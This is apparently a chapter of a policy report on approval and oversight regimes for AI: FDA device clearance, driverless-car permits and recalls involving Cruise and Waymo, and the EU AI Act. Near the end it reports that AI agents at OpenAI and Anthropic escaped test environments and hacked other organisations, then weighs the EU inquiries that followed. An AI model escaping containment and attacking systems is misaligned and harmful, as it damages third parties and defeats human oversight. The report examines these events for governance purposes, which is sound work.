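Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe further difficulties in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Scientists have some idea of a new drug's likely harms and how to look for them, but they may be unable to put probabilities on the worst outcomes of frontier AI. The harm from AI can also spread well beyond its users, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell still expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more practical.

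The FDA reviews 96 percent of AI devices by comparing them with older ones, whereas advocates of an FDA for AI usually have drug trials in mind. If a new agency copied the FDA's practice for devices, a developer could get a frontier model cleared by showing that it resembled last year's model, even though the differences between the two need testing most.

### The cost of waiting

The oldest objection to requiring approval is that people suffer while they wait for useful products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962. He argued that patients had lost more by missing out on good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they take the blame for approving a harmful product, while the patients who die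 because a good one came late are rarely identified.

Defenders of approval reply that new drugs also became rarer in countries that had not changed their laws, so the 1962 rules cannot explain the whole decline. They can also point to thalidomide, which injured thousands of babies in countries that allowed it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it in 1960 without better evidence of safety, before doctors knew it caused birth defects. Approval also helps good products sell, because it gives doctors some reason to trust them.

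The charge that FDA review delays products looks weaker for AI devices than for drugs. Mesko counts 335 authorisations in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe pressure towards clearance rather than delay, because investors reward a start-up for getting it and insurers may pay for a cleared device without evidence that it helps patients. Even so, the FDA has considered exempting several types of radiology software from the 510(k) route.

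Testing software can also be much faster than testing a drug. The Michigan researchers examined Epic's model using records of past hospital stays, so they needed no new patients. A similar study before the 2018 release might have taken months, and hospitals would have learned of the model's weaknesses before relying on it for three years. Finding out whether alerts save lives would still require a trial with patients and staff.

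Lee and colleagues suggest shortening the wait for that evidence by having clearances expire unless the maker supplies it. Patients would get a promising tool early, and its maker would have a deadline for proving that it works. The FDA would have to be willing to withdraw software that hospitals had built into their daily work.

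## Driverless car permits, crash reports and recalls

A passenger in a driverless taxi accepts the company's terms in an app, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers never agreed to share the road with the taxi. Their safety depends on testing. No regulator can finish that testing before release, because the worst failures are too rare to show up in a trial and the software keeps changing.

The main American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. It was running cars in 15 US cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

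### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Suppose a car makes *n* independent trips, each with the same unknown probability *p* of a failure. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a perfect record is unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trips without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the car fails on at most about 3 trips in 1,000.

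*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5 percent chance of passing. After a single death, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion.

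Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

The calculation also makes assumptions that rarely hold. It treats every mile as equally risky, but a million dry miles in Phoenix reveal little about how a car will drive in Boston snow. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) points out that the test miles must cover the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the human miles. The calculation also assumes that the software does not change. A company that updates its software every month would strictly have to restart the count after each update, or show that miles driven on earlier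 versions still count.

But the calculation leaves out everything engineers know before the car sets off. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the objection that nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it. That confidence reduces the number of miles needed, but the result then depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start, which is hard to measure.

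### Three ways to regulate

The US federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls, but no federal standard covers how well software drives.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise. NHTSA says the notifications it received before then were limited and varied by manufacturer. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and someone died, someone went to hospital, or a pedestrian or other unprotected road user was hit. Some laws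 on frontier models now require incident reports too.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Its chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that developers would "spend less time on unnecessary process". The order is temporary, and in 2026 the agency sought to extend it. The reports count crashes but don't give the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

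California requires driverless car companies to have a permit at each stage of testing and release. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* explains that a company must first test with a safety driver in the car, then without one. It needs another permit to open the service to the public, and a second state agency decides whether it may charge for rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend the permits it issues at any time.

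In April 2026 the DMV extended this system to heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that developers must drive up to 500,000 test miles and submit a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. By the 3/*n* rule, 500,000 miles without a failure would show only that the truck fails less than once every 167,000 miles. Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death. The required testing can therefore reveal a truck that drives badly, but it is too little to detect one that kills slightly more often than a human driver would.

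Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a traffic offence, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval, monitoring and liability in one law. The government may authorise a car only if the car can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than the American road death rate, which includes deaths caused by drunk and exhausted drivers.

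Under the British Act, a named company is legally responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime. Inspectors investigate serious incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. Under an earlier law, from 2018, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without having to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer.

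| | US federal law | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Maker certifies its own car | Permits for supervised tests, driverless tests and public use | Government authorisation |
| In use | Crash reports and defect investigations | Company reports and police notices | Monitoring and no-blame investigations |
| After a bad result | Recall or fine | Restriction, suspension or loss of a permit | Fine, restriction, suspension or loss of authorisation |

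The British system is still largely untried. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software misidentified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

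Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting with officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to review the company's conduct, found that employees had intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its account to journalists and its first written crash report to NHTSA.

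The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a crash.

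The following year, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it stopped the business in its main market. General Motors gave up on the taxi service in December 2024.

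The case shows that a testing regime is weak when the regulator depends on the company's own account. Cruise controlled the car, the recordings and the employees who could interpret them, and it could decide what to point out in a meeting. Requiring companies to hand over the complete video and sensor logs soon after every serious crash would give them less choice about what to disclose. Officials would still need engineers who could work out why the car started moving again.

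### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published much more about its crashes than its competitors have. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers examined 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human at the wheel. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. In an update covering 127 million miles through September 2025, Waymo reported 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 80 percent fewer involving any injury.

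The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. The researchers adjusted it for the areas where Waymo operates and for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. If the second adjustment is too large, it overstates the human crash rate and makes Waymo look safer by comparison. Outsiders can check the number of Waymo crashes against NHTSA's public reports, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

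Critics also object that the baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, while Waymo runs a well-maintained fleet of recent models. Waymo chooses where to operate, and during most of this period it kept its passengers off freeways. A comparison with a sober driver in a new car would be fairer, particularly for a regulator that wants to apply the British standard.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re answered part of this objection in a 2024 study. They compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in general and against drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. But the newer cars still had some drunk drivers, and Waymo employees helped write this study too.

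There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers, but not that they cause fewer deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Those miles also combine many versions of the software, so they describe the fleet's history better than the current version.

### When a recall does not fix the fault

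A good average safety record can also hide a specific dangerous behavior. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall covering a software update that it said it had finished installing by 17 November.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for having the corrected software in place.

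Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with children or anyone else, so these incidents do not count toward its crash rate. A regulator that looked only at crash reports would not have learned of the problem until a car hit someone. The Austin school district found the incidents through cameras on its buses, which gave it evidence independent of the company.

Testing a specific situation takes far less driving than proving a car safe in general. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Some of these could take place on a closed course or in simulation. The encounters would have to vary, because 3,000 runs past the same bus on the same sunny street are not independent trials. Testers also have to anticipate a situation, such as a stopped school bus, before they can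 test for it.

Waymo has found it just as hard to fix how its cars handle freeway construction zones. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). This was the company's fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026).

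On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling the company's driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that earlier restrictions and corrections, imposed after similar incidents in May, had not solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

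Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that no car hit anything. It still suspended freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It then announced two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem at the time of filing, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

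California's permits worked better here than the recalls. The DMV could act on near misses, before a car hit a road worker, and it could bar Waymo from freeways while still allowing it on city streets. It also put the burden of proof on Waymo. After the school bus recall, Waymo's cars stayed on the road, and almost a year passed before NHTSA formally asked whether the remedy had worked.

### Whether Congress will replace the state rules

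Congress has not yet passed a law on driverless car safety. The leading bill is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* explains that manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case and that a national database would record both crashes and mileage, which would close the gap in NHTSA's reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the bill would also override state laws on driverless vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels.

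A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, although she expected an eventual agreement. The power of the states was one of the main disputes. Supporters want a single set of national rules and argue that driverless cars will save lives, since human error causes most crashes. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the subcommittee that some of the proposals before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" (Brooks (2026), in *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*).

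The November freeway ban strengthens the case against overriding the states. If Congress took away California's permit powers without giving NHTSA similar ones, regulators would have to rely on recalls, which had already failed to keep Waymo's cars out of construction zones.

Legislation for driverless trucks has advanced more easily. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill with a federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a human operator on board.

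That bill was not law by mid-November either. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that campaigners want to scrap it, partly because they fear a rapid rollout of untested vehicles. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee from January 2027, has said he will not start from scratch. Any bill Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

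NHTSA can write some rules without waiting for Congress. By July 2026 it was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations, includes a proposal to identify the driving skills these cars need and test them in an objective and repeatable way. The agency plans to begin by asking the public how to measure those skills.

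## The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates AI in hospitals, offices, schools and courts under a single law, whereas the United States mostly regulates it field by field. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's summary of the law, *AI Act*, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps. It also requires testing for "high-risk" systems, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Most other AI faces few new duties.

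In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which will not apply to hiring software until 2 December 2027. No developer has yet had to take such software through the whole procedure.

### Classifying software that ranks applicants

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example. It can extend the list under Article 7(1).

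Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk label. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format performs a narrow procedural task, so its developer may treat it as ordinary software. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. Unlike in New York, a ranking system is covered regardless of how heavily the employer relies on it.

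A developer that claims the exception must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes the requirement to include a summary of those reasons in the database. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

### What the developer must test

The developer has to manage the software's risks for as long as it is in use. The developer first identifies the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. For example, the software might mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers returning to work, or store managers might ignore all applicants ranked below the top ten. The developer then changes the design where it can and deals with the remaining risks through safeguards and instructions. Before sale, it must test the software against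 measures and thresholds it set in advance.

Developers must use representative training data and check it for bias. This may require information about ethnicity or health, which the GDPR specially protects. Developers may use such information to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough, but they must delete it afterwards. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to employers and other deployers. The change could help fill the kind of data gaps that weakened many of New York's audits, but only if applicants are willing to supply the information.

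The software must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer declares in the instructions. A person must be able to oversee it, so a recruiter should be able to understand its limits, override a ranking and stop the software. The supermarket has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Engineers can't work out what to measure from the word "appropriate". The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Developers do not have to follow the standards, but once the Commission has approved one, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the duties it covers.

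Small details in a standard can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the Lyon company requires its software to shortlist qualified women at least 90 percent as often as qualified men. In a test on old applications from 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, the software shortlists 580 women and 620 men. The ratio is 0.58 / 0.62 ≈ 0.94, which is above the limit, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.87 to just over 1, so the true ratio could be below 0.90. With 4,000 people in each group and the same shortlisting rates, the interval would run from 0.903 to 0.970, entirely above the limit.

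A standard could require the whole interval to be above the limit. The first test would then fail and the second would pass. The standard might still let the company choose the 90 percent figure.

### Who examines the system before sale

The developer of hiring software carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality controls, technical file and design against the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration that the software complies. It then adds the CE mark and registers the software in the EU database. It must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but nobody outside the company has to see the test results before an employer starts using the software.

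Some other systems need a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Many notified bodies are private companies.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other uses in Annex III | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied approved standards; otherwise a notified body |
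| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

Software that detects bleeding in the brain belongs in the last row. A notified body would check the software against both medical device law and the AI Act in one procedure.

Critics object that developers assess most high-risk uses themselves. The Lyon company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough, much as chatbot operators will under California's Adam's Law. According to the Act's preamble, self-assessment is justified, at least for an initial phase, because professional certifiers had little experience with AI. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring software without a new law.

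Outside assessment has its own weaknesses, since the developer pays the notified body. A German notified body had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Self-assessment also carries some risk for a dishonest developer, because authorities can inspect the file, order the product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. How much this deters developers depends on how often authorities check.

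### Consent to a trial

The Act allows developers to test unfinished software on real applicants, but generally requires the applicants' informed consent. The Lyon company would first send a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan usually counts as approved. The trial can last six months, and the company can extend it once for another six months.

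The company must explain the purpose, conditions and length of the trial to each applicant and obtain their freely given consent. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the trial does not harm the participants and the police delete the participants' data afterwards.

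Applicants asked for consent may suspect that refusing will count against them, even if they are told it won't. Refusals can also distort the test. For example, if older applicants refuse more often, the trial will provide little evidence of how the software treats them.

Once the software is on sale, the supermarket only has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and the Act gives them no right to refuse. Applicants therefore have more say over a six-month trial than over the finished product, which makes sense only if the software was properly assessed between the two.

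The Digital Omnibus lets member states allow similar trials of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. Participants must consent to these trials too, but a pedestrian crossing the road near a test car is probably not a participant.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the developer to actively collect and analyse data on the software's performance after sale. The plan for this is part of the technical file. The Lyon company would need the supermarket's help, because the supermarket knows whom it interviewed and hired. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, three months before the duties begin for hiring software.

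Under Article 73, the developer must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure. If a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model, it usually reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models.

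Unlawful discrimination by the Lyon software could be a serious incident, but it is hard to notice because a rejected woman sees only her own rejection and the supermarket sees a list of plausible candidates. Someone has to compare the results for men and women to find the pattern, so the reports required by Article 73 depend on the monitoring required by Article 72. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 but had not finished it by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

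Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of such monitoring and reporting in past failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other irrelevant cases. This left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then checked the reports, using automated analysis based largely on keywords, for evidence that companies had done what the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework call for.

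| Regime | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | No evidence of monitoring in 77.1 percent of incidents |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No evidence of a report in 82.9 percent of the incidents serious enough to need one |
| GDPR | Too little evidence to judge 92.2 percent of the 219 incidents it covered |
| US framework | The company withdrew, suspended or recalled the system in 57.5 percent of incidents, mostly under outside pressure |

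These figures do not measure lawbreaking, because Articles 72 and 73 were not yet binding when most of the incidents happened. A company could also have monitored its system, or sent a confidential report to an authority, without any journalist mentioning it.

Mumtaz and colleagues attach most importance to who detected each incident. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those, 87.5 percent showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3 percent of the incidents that outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the companies that detected their own incidents may already have been better run. A bigger problem is that the coding rules treated the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so part of the difference results from the rules themselves.

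The finding that outsiders detected 95 percent of the incidents is more useful, although the database will miss many problems that companies found and fixed quietly. Outsiders can notice a chatbot that insults customers, but they would struggle to notice biased hiring software because no outsider sees all the applications.

### Software that changes after its assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A developer can describe future changes in advance and then make them without a new assessment, much as the FDA allows for medical software.

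*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives an example in which this line is hard to draw. A hospital uses certified software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the software was built for. The developer retrains it overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce age bias and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes that the developer doesn't oversee. The software's accuracy stays the same, so the developer insists it is still the same system. Many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment, and some no longer trust it.

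Ferrario proposes identifying a system by its purpose, the commitments it must meet to work properly (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them over time. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, because the fairness rules and the new explanations changed the commitments. Taken literally, though, the test requires performance to stay at the same level, so a clear improvement could also produce a new system. Ferrario offers the test as a way to think about audits and has not tried it as a compliance procedure. Ferrario's most practical suggestion is that developers describe a system's intended purpose precisely enough for others to test.

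AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, raise a different problem because users can give them new purposes. Suppose a supermarket manager gives a general-purpose agent access to an inbox and asks it to shortlist candidates from 300 applicants. Nobody sold or tested the agent as hiring software. Under Article 25, the supermarket may have turned the agent into a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose. The supermarket would then take on the developer's duties, including testing and conformity assessment, which it is not equipped to perform.

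The Digital Omnibus requires the original developer to help in such cases by supplying documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the supermarket without this help. The developer would still have to follow the separate rules for the underlying model, but those address large-scale dangers, and following them would not reveal that the agent prefers applicants called Thomas.

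### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems:

- the rules that decide which systems are high-risk (Articles 6 and 7), except the Commission's duty to publish guidelines
- the requirements for the systems themselves, including risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 8 to 15)
- the duties of developers, importers, distributors and deployers (Articles 16 to 27).

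For the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The articles on conformity assessment, registration, monitoring and incident reports formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the delay does not explicitly include them. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is not yet in force, so they will probably have little practical effect until it is.

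The main argument for waiting is that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had originally been due to finish them in 2025. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) adds that member states were slow to set up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only five states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement, and three more had done so provisionally. Without standards, the Lyon company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and many countries would have had hardly anyone to check whether it was right.

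Critics see the delay as a concession to industry. To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* reported that the original proposal followed pressure from large technology companies, though a Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". The delay leaves applicants without the new protections for another 16 months while employers keep using the software.

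The most specific objection concerns systems already on sale. If the Lyon company starts selling its software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private employer could use an old system indefinitely. The original Act contained the same exemption, so the delay gives developers 16 more months to qualify for it. Daily AI Bites' *EU AI Act delays create regulatory gray zone* (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who called the combination of exemption and delay "a loophole".

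Developers update their software often, so many will eventually lose the exemption. But they will have an incentive to describe each update as minor, and the dispute in Ferrario's hospital suggests that people could argue for a long time about whether an update is minor.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These are mostly disclosure duties. The Act requires testing only for models with "systemic risk".

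The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it is over the line. With half as many tokens it would be under.

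This kind of threshold is easy to apply, and a company can calculate the figure before training begins. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk or change the threshold, and a company can argue that its large model poses no such risk.

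Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. No authority has to approve a model before its release.

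The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to involve outside evaluators in most cases, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

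These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding information or access to a model can itself lead to a fine, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

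### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came within weeks, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

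On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. Both incidents occurred during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exclusion by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

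The Commission has some support for a broad reading. In its 2025 guidelines, it treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, well before release, and expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits the incidents poorly. The Act uses it for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to get out. The answer may also depend on whether each model was already on sale.

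If the lawyers are right, a company could run its most capable model for months while putting other people's computers at risk, and the Act would not apply until release. A broad reading also has a drawback, since a company that tests for dangerous abilities would risk a fine whenever a test went wrong, and might test less. The Commission could reduce that problem by penalising poor containment and late reporting, but not the decision to run a dangerous test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts were already questioning the limits of these powers in September. The EU's courts would make the final decision if either company challenged a fine.

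### What a harmed person can do

If the supermarket rejects a woman, she will have two new rights under the Act. She can ask the supermarket for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can also complain to the national authority if she thinks somebody broke the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account, but it doesn't have to rule on her case, and the Act gives her no right to compensation.

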